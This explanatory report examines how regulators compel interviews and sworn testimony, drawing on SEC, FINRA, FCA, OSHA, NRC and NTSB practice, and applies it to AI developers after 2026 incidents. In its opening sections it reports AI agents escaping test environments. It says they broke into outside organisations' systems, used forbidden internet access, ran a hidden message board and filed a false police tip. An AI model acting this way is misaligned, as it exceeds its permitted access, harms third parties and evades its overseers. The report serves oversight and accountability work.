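# Compelled Interviews and Sworn Testimony of AI Company Staff as a Tool of Oversight

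## What a compelled interview is and why it is being used on AI developers

On 26 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, demanded testimony from executives of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had also received such demands.

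In a compelled interview, the law requires a person to attend and answer questions, with penalties for refusal. Answers given under oath or affirmation are sworn testimony, and knowingly lying in them about something material is perjury. Regulators in finance, workplace safety, transport and arms control have long questioned people inside the organisations they oversee. AI regulators have only begun to question people at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

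### The agent incidents of 2026

The FTC's demands follow a series of incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction. In most of these incidents, agents left the closed environments where companies were testing them and broke into someone else's systems.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported the first on 21 July. Its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent. Anthropic then began searching its own test records, and a week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first of them in April. Anthropic had reached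 two of the three by then, and neither had noticed the break-in.

More followed. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists a disclosure by Meta on 5 August, one by Google in September and several more from OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported an incident from its own tests of a Claude model on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Six of the companies' cases have a public date for both the event and its disclosure, and the gap runs from ten days to about eight months:

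| Developer and outside system | Event (2026) | Disclosure (2026) | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: third-party systems | January | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after a press inquiry |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
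| OpenAI: Hugging Face | from 11 July | 21 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |

(The Philadelphia case involved no break-in. A model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the site marked it as spam.)

A company may disclose an incident late because it was slow to find it or because it chose to stay silent. Anthropic found the January intrusion only in August, when it came across a batch of records that its first search had missed. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters dispatch, states that OpenAI chose not to disclose its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters published the story. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that the silence lasted weeks. The list of known incidents is probably incomplete. Mills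 (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were still working through tens of thousands of incidents, though that number doesn't indicate how serious they were.

Both companies later revised their first accounts, and the revisions matter more to an interviewer than the dates. In July OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that an internal team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May, some six weeks before the intrusion. The board's existence and the significance of the messages "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled a related security alarm on 5 July. That phrase is equally consistent with nobody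 passing the warning on and with the leaders receiving it but failing to grasp it, and the people involved could say which happened.

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend), because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew much of that explanation. After longer analysis, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. It blamed its wish to publish quickly, which is a fair excuse but also a reason for investigators to treat any early explanation as provisional.

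### Documents, written answers, models and people

A regulator looking into events like these can ask for documents, written answers, access to a model, or answers from a person.

Most inquiries start with documents. Investigators demand them through a subpoena, which can also require testimony, or a civil investigative demand (CID), a similar order that some US agencies can issue before any lawsuit. The FTC had already sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Documents are especially useful because people wrote them before the investigation began, so they stay the same when interests change. At an AI developer they also include logs of what each model did, far more than anyone can read. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which a first filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude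 itself to review. But searchers find only what they think to look for, as the missed batch shows. A company may also withhold anything covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. When lawyers run the internal review of an incident, the privilege can cover much of the most useful material.

Written answers suit facts that people can't be expected to remember, such as how many test runs had internet access, on what dates, and under whose authority. The company has time to check its answers, and an officer may have to swear to them, but the company also has time to have lawyers draft them. OpenAI's public update of 28 July reads much like such an answer, though no regulator had ordered it. OpenAI wrote that, "based on our review to date", it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. An interviewer could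 immediately ask how much the review had covered by that date and who was deciding what counted as severe. In writing, each of those questions would require another letter and another wait.

An evaluator with access to a model can check a company's explanation of what the model did. Anthropic's researchers, for example, restarted Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This was strong evidence against the July explanation. However, a regulator who tests only products on the market will miss internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

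A person can explain why a team made a choice, what the alternatives were, what colleagues knew and which file holds the record, and the interviewer can follow up within seconds. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. An email could prove that an employee sent an executive such a warning, but an interviewer would need to ask the two of them whether the executive took it in and what he or she said about it in a meeting without minutes. Their answers would need checking, because people forget, protect themselves and their friends, and in a large company see only part of what happened. Testimony is therefore most useful to an interviewer who has read the documents first.

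### From conversation to oath

An official can question an engineer in four ways, in order of increasing legal force: an informal conversation, a voluntary interview, an interview in which the engineer must legally answer, and testimony under oath. The penalties below are those of US federal law unless another country is named.

An engineer has no duty to take part in an informal conversation, such as a phone call, a briefing or a few words after a meeting, and faces no consequences for declining. An engineer who starts the conversation may be making a protected disclosure, which is a report that the employer cannot legally punish them for making. But anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. "Material" means roughly that the statement could influence the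 agency's decision. The offence requires no oath, recording or warning. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents had visited a union official at home and asked whether he had taken money or gifts from a company whose workers his union represented. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for falsely answering "no".

Lying to a US agency is legally risky even when the speaker is not under oath, though people usually assume otherwise. A voluntary interview differs from compelled testimony in what happens to a person who refuses to answer.

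A voluntary interview is questioning that a person may decline or stop partway through without legal penalty. It differs from a chat mainly in its preparation, with a set date, a list of topics, a note-taker and usually lawyers. Refusing may still have consequences, since the agency can then compel an interview and an employer that has promised to cooperate may be displeased. Lying carries the same criminal risk as it does in a chat.

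Interviews by private evaluators rank a little below this level. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's September agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, partly fits this description. It runs for an initial eight weeks and permits employees to share confidential information. That removes one common reason for silence, but the permission does not oblige them to speak, and lying to METR would not ordinarily fall under the false-statement law, because METR is not a government agency. The company also sets the limits of access. METR's earlier 91-page report on the Hugging Face intrusion was based on only part of OpenAI's data.

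At the third level, the law requires people to answer questions, but not under oath. British workplace-safety inspectors have this kind of power. Refusing to answer or knowingly giving a false answer is an offence. In exchange, prosecutors cannot use the answers as evidence against the person who gave them. Many such powers include a similar protection, though its terms vary a lot between statutes.

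Testimony under oath is the strongest form of compelled interview. In an FTC investigation, it is given at an investigational hearing, which the agency records. In a lawsuit, it is given at a deposition, where lawyers question a witness before trial. Private parties can use depositions as well as governments. If someone ignores a US agency's order to testify, the agency usually asks a court to enforce the order rather than punishing the person itself. A witness who then defies the judge is in contempt and can be fined or jailed until they answer.

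A witness may still lawfully refuse to answer particular questions under the privilege against self-incrimination, the right to withhold answers that could help convict them of a crime. The government can remove that ground for refusal by granting use immunity, a guarantee that prosecutors will not use the compelled answers against the witness or, under US law, any evidence derived from them. The witness can still be prosecuted for lying in the immunised testimony.

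A lie under oath is perjury. The maximum sentence under the general federal perjury statute is five years, the same as for an unsworn false statement, but the oath adds formality and normally a transcript of the exact question and answer. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account, which he did not mention. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead, and that the questioner is responsible for noticing the evasion and following up. An AI executive who is asked "Did your agents break into other companies?" and truthfully answers "We reported the Hugging Face incident in July" would likewise not be committing perjury.

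### Supervision and investigation

Powers and rights also depend on why the regulator is asking. A supervisory examination is a routine inspection of a firm, made without suspicion of a violation. The examiner talks to whoever runs the relevant process to learn how the firm works and where it is weak, and typically ends with a list of things to fix. The firm cooperates because the law that lets it operate gives the examiner access. Most of the conversations are undramatic, which helps staff get used to them and helps the examiner learn what normal looks like.

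An investigation starts from a suspected violation, and the person being interviewed may turn out to be a suspect. The agency is collecting evidence that it may have to defend in court, so it relies on formal orders, and the witness has more reason to bring a lawyer, contest the scope of the questions or invoke the privilege. An examination can turn into an investigation if the examiner finds signs of wrongdoing and refers them for enforcement, and remarks that an engineer made in a routine meeting may then become evidence. A careful interviewer tells staff at the start which kind of inquiry it is, and tells them if that changes.

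The FTC's demands are part of an investigation into unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. Investigators can ask about safety testing where it bears on such conduct, but they have no general authority to check on testing every quarter. European officials face a similar limit. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the same incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape a test environment.

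Routine oversight of AI developers in the United States consists mostly of promises. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits participating companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. These commitments cover much the same ground as a supervisory examination. But Lau and colleagues class the accord as voluntary, and an engineer who declined to talk to one of those auditors would have to answer to their employer but not to a court.

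## How financial regulators question employees

A stockbroker who refuses to answer a regulator's questions has far more to lose than an AI engineer who turns away an auditor under the September accord. Financial regulators differ in how they can press employees to answer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, needs a court to force an answer, but the brokers' own industry body can end the career of a broker who refuses without going to court. Bank examiners seldom have to compel answers, because they talk to staff all year round.

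### An SEC investigation, step by step

An SEC investigation often begins with unusual trading or with a tip, for which the agency may later pay an award. Enforcement staff open an informal inquiry, and they generally have sixty days to close it or turn it into an investigation, according to Whiteford's *The SEC Rewrote Its Enforcement Manual*. They can't compel anyone to answer questions until they obtain a formal order.

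SEC staff can still ask witnesses to talk voluntarily. Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), which guides staff without binding the agency, staff who call a witness must first explain why the SEC wants the information, how officials may use it, and that the witness can decline without penalty. Ideally, at least two staff members take part, because one may later have to testify about what the witness said. They need the witness's consent and a supervisor's approval to record the conversation. A witness can also agree to testify before a court reporter, even under oath, and still leave at any time.

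To compel testimony, SEC staff need a formal order of investigation, which describes the suspected violations in general terms and names the staff members who may issue subpoenas and administer oaths. The SEC can name accountants and analysts as well as lawyers, and an AI regulator could sensibly name engineers too.

From 2009, the SEC's enforcement director could issue formal orders alone. On 10 March 2025 the commissioners, who are presidential appointees, voted along party lines to take that authority back (Vedder Price, *SEC Revokes Enforcement Division's Formal Investigation Authority*, 2025). Staff now write a memo for the director's office, which reviews it and passes it to the commissioners for a vote. One argument for the change is that commissioners learn earlier what their staff are investigating (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Enforcement Director Loses Obama-Era Subpoena Authority*,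 2025). The change also makes an accountable official responsible for every use of compulsion. However, it adds a step before the first subpoena and lets political appointees stop an inquiry when staff have little evidence to defend it with.

Once staff have the order, they send a subpoena. Section 21(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the officers named in the order summon a witness from anywhere in the United States to testify under oath. The witness may ask to see the formal order, and Whiteford advises lawyers to do so at the outset and to check that each subpoena falls within the order's scope. The order won't show whether the SEC suspects the witness. Officially the agency has no "targets", and in *SEC v. O'Brien* (1984) the Supreme Court declined to make it notify the people it was investigating when it subpoenaed others.

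The SEC's staff ask the questions and decide when the court reporter stops recording. The witness may bring a lawyer, who can give advice throughout, take notes for the witness's use and ask a few clarifying questions at the end. Other witnesses and their lawyers normally have to stay out, so that witnesses can't adjust their accounts to match. But the same lawyer may represent several witnesses, which makes it much easier for their accounts to converge. Staff can insist that a witness use a different lawyer if the first is also a potential witness. At an AI developer, that could apply to an in-house lawyer who had helped decide when to disclose an incident.

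Witnesses always have a right to inspect the transcript of their own testimony. They can usually buy a copy, although the SEC may refuse for good cause.

Professional rules in most US jurisdictions bar an SEC lawyer from contacting certain employees of a company that has its own lawyer in the matter, unless that lawyer agrees. These include employees who direct the company's lawyer and those whose acts could make the company liable. The SEC lawyer can contact former employees directly if they have no lawyer of their own. The SEC often relies on foreign regulators to take testimony from witnesses abroad, and in some countries even asking a witness to talk voluntarily may break local law.

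A nervous witness may first negotiate a proffer agreement, in which the SEC promises not to use what the person says on a given day directly against them. This promise is weaker than use immunity because the SEC can still follow leads from the conversation and bring up the statements if the person later testifies differently.

If a witness ignores the subpoena, the SEC asks a federal court to enforce it under section 21(c). Judges normally do so if the investigation has a legitimate purpose, the testimony is relevant, the agency doesn't already have the information, and it has followed its own procedures. The Act also makes unjustified refusal a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison.

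Compelling testimony can be slow. Elon Musk, whose companies include the developer of the Grok AI models, failed to appear in September 2023 for testimony about his purchases of Twitter shares. The SEC went to court the next month and won an order in 2024 requiring him to testify. Musk then missed another session because he was attending a rocket launch, and testified in October 2024. The judge declined to sanction him because he had testified by then and had offered to pay the SEC's travel costs of $2,923.

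### Rule 8210: answer or leave the industry

A broker who resisted questioning as Musk did would probably have lost their job within months. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the SEC's supervision. FINRA has no subpoena power, but its Rule 8210 requires member firms and the people associated with them to hand over records, answer questions and testify, under oath if FINRA staff ask for it. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-11*, FINRA can expel a firm that refuses, or bar an individual who refuses from working for any member firm.

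The rule covers "associated persons," who include partners, officers and directors as well as registered brokers. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* describes how a federal appeals court recently confirmed that the term also includes an owner who controlled a firm without ever registering. People remain subject to the rule for two years after they leave, and a foreign secrecy law does not excuse them from complying. According to FINRA's guidance, a person who receives a request must answer FINRA directly, even if they have already given the information to their employer.

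*Department of Enforcement v. Shadi T. Barakat* (2026) shows how FINRA applies the rule. While examining the brokerage Spartan Capital, FINRA noticed possible churning (trading in customers' accounts to generate commissions) in at least five accounts that Barakat handled. He had left the industry in October 2022. In April 2024 FINRA asked him to testify by video. Its lawyer told him he could appear and answer, settle by agreeing to a bar, or do neither and face a formal complaint.

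When Barakat asked what the questions would be about, the lawyer said only that they concerned trading in customers' accounts at Spartan. Barakat complained that FINRA wasn't telling him anything. After he missed sessions in June and July 2024, FINRA filed its complaint that September, six weeks before his two years ran out. On 13 April 2026 a hearing panel barred him from the industry and ordered him to pay $1,605.32 in costs. The panel did not need proof of churning, because under FINRA's guidelines a bar is the standard penalty for failing to respond at all.

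The process can also be very quick. FINRA asked William Cooke, a former Raymond James broker, to testify on 19 March 2026, and he refused by email the next day. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Ousts Ex-Raymond James Broker Fired Over Handling of Wife's IRA* (2026) reported on 31 March that FINRA had barred him. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Bars Ex-Stifel Advisor Linked to $132M Arb Award* (2025) reported that Chuck Roberts was barred in July 2025 for refusing to testify, despite his 35 years in the industry. FINRA barred 182 people in 2024, 178 in 2023 and 227 in 2022, according to its *Key Statistics*. Those totals cover every kind of misconduct, so they are only an upper limit on the number barred for violating Rule 8210.

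However, barring someone from the industry doesn't produce their testimony. FINRA's lawyer told the Barakat panel that staff could not bring the churning case because they still didn't know enough about the accounts or his reasons for the trades. A person who has already left the industry, or who fears criminal charges, may reasonably prefer a bar to answering questions. The threat works best on people who want to stay in the industry, who are often witnesses rather than culprits.

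In *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, FINRA's outside reviewers, Eckert and Paredes (2026), called for more restraint and proposed letting firms challenge burdensome requests before a neutral decision-maker. They would generally reserve sworn testimony for cases serious or advanced enough to need it, with no more than about three enforcement staff in the room. They also warned against demanding written recollections early, before people have had a chance to refresh their memories. The reviewers based these proposals on dozens of meetings and their own judgement, without analysing case data. FINRA welcomed the proposals in June 2026 but did not commit to adopting all of them.

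Eckert and Paredes advised enforcement lawyers to stay out of meetings with firms during routine examinations. When those lawyers attend, a firm tends to hire its own and treat the meeting as the start of a case, even if no case follows. The advice is relevant to any regulator that conducts both routine inspections and investigations.

### Bank examiners

Bank supervision depends heavily on routine conversations between examiners and bank staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve have long assigned full-time teams to the largest banks. Examiners sit in on meetings, read risk reports and ask the staff who wrote them to explain their contents. Smaller banks get an on-site examination every 12 to 18 months.

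Under 12 U.S.C. 481, examiners of national banks can question a bank's officers and agents under oath. Section 1820 of the same title gives the federal banking agencies a similar power, backed by subpoenas, over insured banks and their affiliates. Neither statute requires suspicion of wrongdoing. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Examiners rarely need to mention these laws, because a bank that refuses to cooperate with its supervisor can expect a poor rating and trouble getting its next merger approved.

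Examiners who are familiar with a bank may accept its staff's answers too readily. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office, one of them nicknamed the "London Whale", lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. A US Senate subcommittee reported the next year that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank. When examiners asked about the portfolio responsible in January 2012, staff said the bank planned to shrink it. Over the next few months the traders roughly tripled it. The examiners did not compare the staff's answer with the trading positions a month later, or notice that some of the unit's regular reports had stopped arriving.

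### The Financial Conduct Authority

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gets its powers to question people from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Act lets it question more people as the suspected misconduct becomes more serious:

| Sections | What the FCA or its investigators can do |
|---|---|
| 165 | Order a regulated firm, or people connected with it, to provide information or documents |
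| 166 | Obtain a report on a firm from an outside expert, usually at the firm's expense |
| 167 and 171 | Investigate a firm's business where there is good reason, and question its staff |
| 168 and 172 | Investigate specific suspected breaches, and question outsiders where necessary or expedient |
| 168 and 173 | For suspected insider dealing, market abuse and similar offences, question anyone who may have relevant information |
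| 169 | Investigate on behalf of a foreign regulator |
| 170 | Notify the person under investigation, with exceptions |
| 174 | Restrict the use of compelled answers against the person who gave them |
| 175 | Require explanations of documents |
| 176 | Enter premises with a warrant |
| 177 | Penalise refusal, falsehood and the destruction of documents |

The Act doesn't provide for an oath, but section 177 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an investigator materially false or misleading information, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. This is broader than American perjury because it covers a witness who asserts something without caring whether it is true. If a witness refuses to cooperate, the investigator reports them to a court, which can punish them as if for contempt unless they have a reasonable excuse, also with up to two years in prison. Compelled answers are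 protected much as they are in British workplace-safety interviews, except in cases about lying.

The FCA has generally used compulsion even with witnesses who would have talked anyway, and has justified this on grounds of fairness, transparency and efficiency. Compulsion also helps employees who owe a duty of confidence to a firm or its clients, because they can answer without having to decide whether to break it. Staff at an AI developer who have signed confidentiality agreements might prefer a compulsory interview for the same reason. However, the FCA normally invites criminal suspects to a voluntary interview under caution, so that prosecutors can use the answers.

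Most employees of regulated firms also have a personal duty to be open and cooperative with regulators. Failing to attend an interview can breach that duty, and they can lose their position as a result. The FCA can therefore threaten a person's career, somewhat as FINRA can with brokers, and can also go to court, as the SEC does.

### Knowing whom to ask

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking found that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime, which came into force for banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. The regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must also keep a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a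 rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

These papers can save an investigator months of finding out who ran a system and who could have stopped it. The first interview can begin with the responsible manager's own statement and move on to what warnings that person received, when, and what they did about each. The manager may still claim not to have known about a problem, but will then have to explain why someone with that job did not know.

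The failed computer migration at the British bank TSB in 2018 is a useful example for AI because the mistake was technical. Many customers lost access to their accounts when the bank moved to a new platform. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure that the supplier gave TSB enough assurance that it was ready to run the platform. The regulator could fine him for this without showing that he had written bad code or lied to anyone.

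Such penalties have been rare, and in 2025 the Treasury consulted on lightening the regime. Personal liability may also make managers more guarded in interviews. But the statements and maps help an investigator even when nobody is punished.

### The LIBOR investigations

For decades, lenders and traders around the world tied their contracts, including some $350 trillion of derivatives, to an interest rate called LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Each morning, every bank on a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate it would pay to borrow from other banks. For the dollar rate, the organisers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest, which left eight estimates when the panel had 16 banks.

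A bank's own traders could gain from tiny changes in the rate. On a $10 billion swap that resets every three months, a rate 0.01 percentage points higher is worth $250,000 to one side. If a bank raised its estimate by 0.02 points, the average might rise by one-eighth of that, or 0.0025 points, which would be worth about $62,500.

The messages made the first part of the case easy to prove. In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, fined Barclays £59.5 million. It had found at least 257 requests to Barclays employees for higher or lower submissions to LIBOR and a related rate, EURIBOR. One employee replied, "Done... for you big boy." At the Swiss bank UBS, investigators found about 2,000 written requests. They also concluded that staff had made many more aloud, which investigators could not count by searching documents.

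Messages were much less useful for investigating Barclays' other misconduct. During the financial crisis, the bank submitted rates that were too low, because high ones made it look weak. In October 2008 Paul Tucker, a senior Bank of England official, called Bob Diamond, who ran Barclays' investment bank. According to Diamond's note of the call, Tucker remarked that the bank's submissions did not always need to be so high. Diamond's deputy, Jerry del Missier, then told staff to lower the submissions.

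Whether this was an order from the central bank depended on what each man had meant and understood. In July 2012 a committee of the British parliament questioned all three. Del Missier testified that he took Diamond's account of the call as an instruction. Diamond denied giving one, and Tucker denied having asked for lower submissions. The Financial Services Authority had concluded that someone misunderstood the message as it passed down the bank. The note alone would have supported a worse interpretation. The testimony showed where their accounts differed, though it couldn't establish who was right.

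On 11 April 2008, during a routine call about market conditions, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked a Barclays employee about LIBOR. The employee, who was not under subpoena or oath, admitted that the bank was not posting "an honest LIBOR". The New York Fed heard this four years before the first fine. It passed the concern on to other officials and later proposed reforms to the British authorities, but nobody with the power to stop the false submissions did so, and Barclays continued them into 2009.

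Several of the criminal cases over Libor eventually failed. Tom Hayes, a trader at UBS and then Citigroup, gave Britain's Serious Fraud Office 82 hours of voluntary interviews in 2013, in which he admitted acting dishonestly and described other people's roles. He later said he had cooperated because he feared extradition to the United States. A jury convicted him in 2015, but another jury acquitted the six brokers accused of helping him. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that, as a matter of law, a Libor submission could not be genuine if trading interests had influenced it. In the United States, an appeals court threw out two other traders' convictions in *United States v. Allen* (2017) because a key witness had read their compelled British testimony.

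Regulators and prosecutors did better against the banks. Banks paid around $9 billion in penalties worldwide, and Barclays' chairman and Diamond, by then its chief executive, resigned. In 2013 Britain made submitting rates for LIBOR a regulated activity and required each submitting bank to name a person responsible for it. The last versions of LIBOR ended in 2024.

### What AI oversight lacks

Nobody needs a licence to train or test an AI model, so a regulator can't threaten an engineer with exclusion from the industry. Someone who defies a subpoena can keep working while the agency goes to court, as Musk did. The companies that signed the September accord could make cooperation with auditors a condition of employment, but an engineer fired for refusing could still go to work for a competitor.

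An industry body with FINRA's powers would need a statute behind it. Brokers accept Rule 8210 because they can't do business with the public outside the system, and because a government agency and then the courts can review FINRA's actions against them. In *Wilfredo Felix v. SEC*, for example, the D.C. Circuit upheld a finding that a broker had ignored requests for information, after FINRA and the SEC had both ruled. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* explains that the same court faulted FINRA for expelling a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC could consider the merits. That ruling was narrow and preliminary, but a private AI regulator that could end careers on its own authority would face the same objection.

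AI engineers also lack detailed conduct rules. A bank investigator can ask whether a trader recorded a call or disclosed a conflict of interest, and compare the answer with a written duty. Laws such as the EU's AI Act put duties on AI companies, but engineers have no comparable personal rules about when to stop a test or whom to warn. The LIBOR cases involved a similar gap, because submitting rates was not a regulated activity when the misconduct took place. Regulators could still compel interviews and fine banks under general principles, but convicting individuals was much harder when lawyers could argue for a decade about what an honest submission was. Testimony about a "reckless" test of an AI agent could lead to similar disputes if nobody had defined adequate care beforehand.

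Finance firms must also keep many of the records that make interviews productive. Since 2021, American regulators have fined them billions of dollars for failing to keep business messages that staff sent on personal apps. An AI developer's logs may be far more detailed than a bank's, but in most cases the developer decides what to log and how long to keep it.

Compared with bank supervision, the largest gap in AI oversight is probably the lack of permanent examiners. METR's initial agreement with Anthropic was for only eight weeks, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models but doesn't supervise the companies that make them. An official who first meets staff after an incident won't know how they normally describe a near miss or when particular reports usually arrive. The London Whale case shows that on-site examiners can still miss problems, but the OCC's examiners could at least go back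 to earlier answers and reports.

Naming the people responsible would be the easiest of these arrangements to copy. Regulators who can already demand documents from a developer could ask who approved each high-risk test, who could halt it, and who received the security alarms. An investigator with that list could have gone straight to the people who handled OpenAI's alarm on 5 July.

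## How safety investigators and weapons inspectors question employees

An investigator interviewing the people who handled OpenAI's alarm on 5 July would first have to decide what to tell them about how their answers could be used. Financial regulators mostly collect answers in order to punish someone. Workplace and nuclear regulators do the same when they suspect a violation, but their inspectors also talk to staff when they don't suspect one. Accident investigators look for causes and leave others to decide who was at fault. British safety inspectors do prosecute, but the law protects the people they compel to answer. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq had a broader formal right to interviews than any of these officials, but they could seldom exercise it.

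### Private questions in the workplace

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect a site without suspecting a violation. Since *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an employer can insist on a warrant, but a judge can issue one based on a neutral inspection schedule. *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* (29 U.S.C. 657) allows inspectors, once inside, to "question privately" any employer, owner, operator, agent or employee.

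OSHA's field manual entitles inspectors to interview non-managerial employees in private, even if the employer objects, according to J. J. Keller's *Is a company required to let OSHA privately interview an employee* (2025). The employer may send someone to accompany the inspector around the site, but that person may not sit in on these interviews. Companies usually want a lawyer present when a manager is interviewed, because a manager's knowledge of a hazard can count as the company's own.

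A worker can decline an OSHA interview. The agency can then order the worker to testify under oath, but, like the SEC, it needs a court to enforce the order.

Several smaller provisions of the U.S. Code help inspectors hear from people who would not otherwise come forward. If the workers have no representative at the inspection, the inspector must consult "a reasonable number" of them about health and safety. Workers who request an inspection in writing can have their names removed from the employer's copy. OSHA may not evaluate its inspectors by how many citations they issue, which gives workers slightly more reason to believe that an inspector wants to learn about conditions in the workplace.

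OSHA fines employers, not workers, so a machine operator who admits to skipping a safety step has more to fear from the boss than from the government. Private interviews ease that fear fairly well in a factory where forty people do the same job. They would work less well at an AI developer if only three people knew about a decision, because the company could easily guess which of them had talked.

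### Nuclear inspectors and nuclear investigators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses different people for routine inspections and for investigations of wrongdoing. Its regulation *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers* allows inspectors to consult workers privately as much as they think necessary. Workers may also privately tell an inspector about any past or present condition that may have led to a violation.

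The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Office of Investigations* rule assigns allegations of wrongdoing by licensees and their contractors to a separate unit. According to the NRC, the unit's special agents interview witnesses, review documents and borrow technical staff when they need engineering help. Other NRC staff then read the agents' report and consider civil penalties, and the agency refers cases of proven wilful wrongdoing to the Justice Department.

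When the NRC subpoenas people for interviews, it keeps them and their lawyers apart from other witnesses unless the interviewing official decides otherwise. Each witness may bring a lawyer. The official can exclude a lawyer who represents multiple parties, such as the witness and the company, but only with "concrete evidence" that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the inquiry. The agency adopted this standard after losing in court. The official must give written reasons within five working days. The witness then has five days to appeal, and an appeal suspends the subpoena until the commission rules.

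The Davis-Besse case shows what such investigations have to prove. In March 2002, workers at the Ohio reactor found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. A few months earlier, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let the reactor keep running past the end of 2001, partly by describing past inspections of the lid as more thorough than they had been. The company later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

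Documents could show that the descriptions were wrong, but a case against an individual depended on what that person knew. In 2007 a jury convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, of concealing facts from the NRC, and acquitted a contractor on trial with him. The NRC had separately banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years, but its licensing board overturned the ban in 2009 because NRC staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false. The jury and the board reached opposite conclusions about what Geisen knew, even though investigators had subpoenas, special agents and years to work.

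### Looking for causes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It tries to establish the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot make anyone adopt them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", and the NTSB does not conduct them to determine liability or blame.

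Under the U.S. Code, officials designated by the Board can administer oaths and subpoena witnesses from anywhere in the country. Like OSHA, the Board can go to court to enforce a subpoena, though most people talk without one.

Anyone the NTSB interviews may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer. The representative may support and advise the witness but may not add to the testimony or speak for the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove a representative who does either. Under the eCFR rules for the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, a witness who comes voluntarily has no right to a lawyer, but the investigator may allow one.

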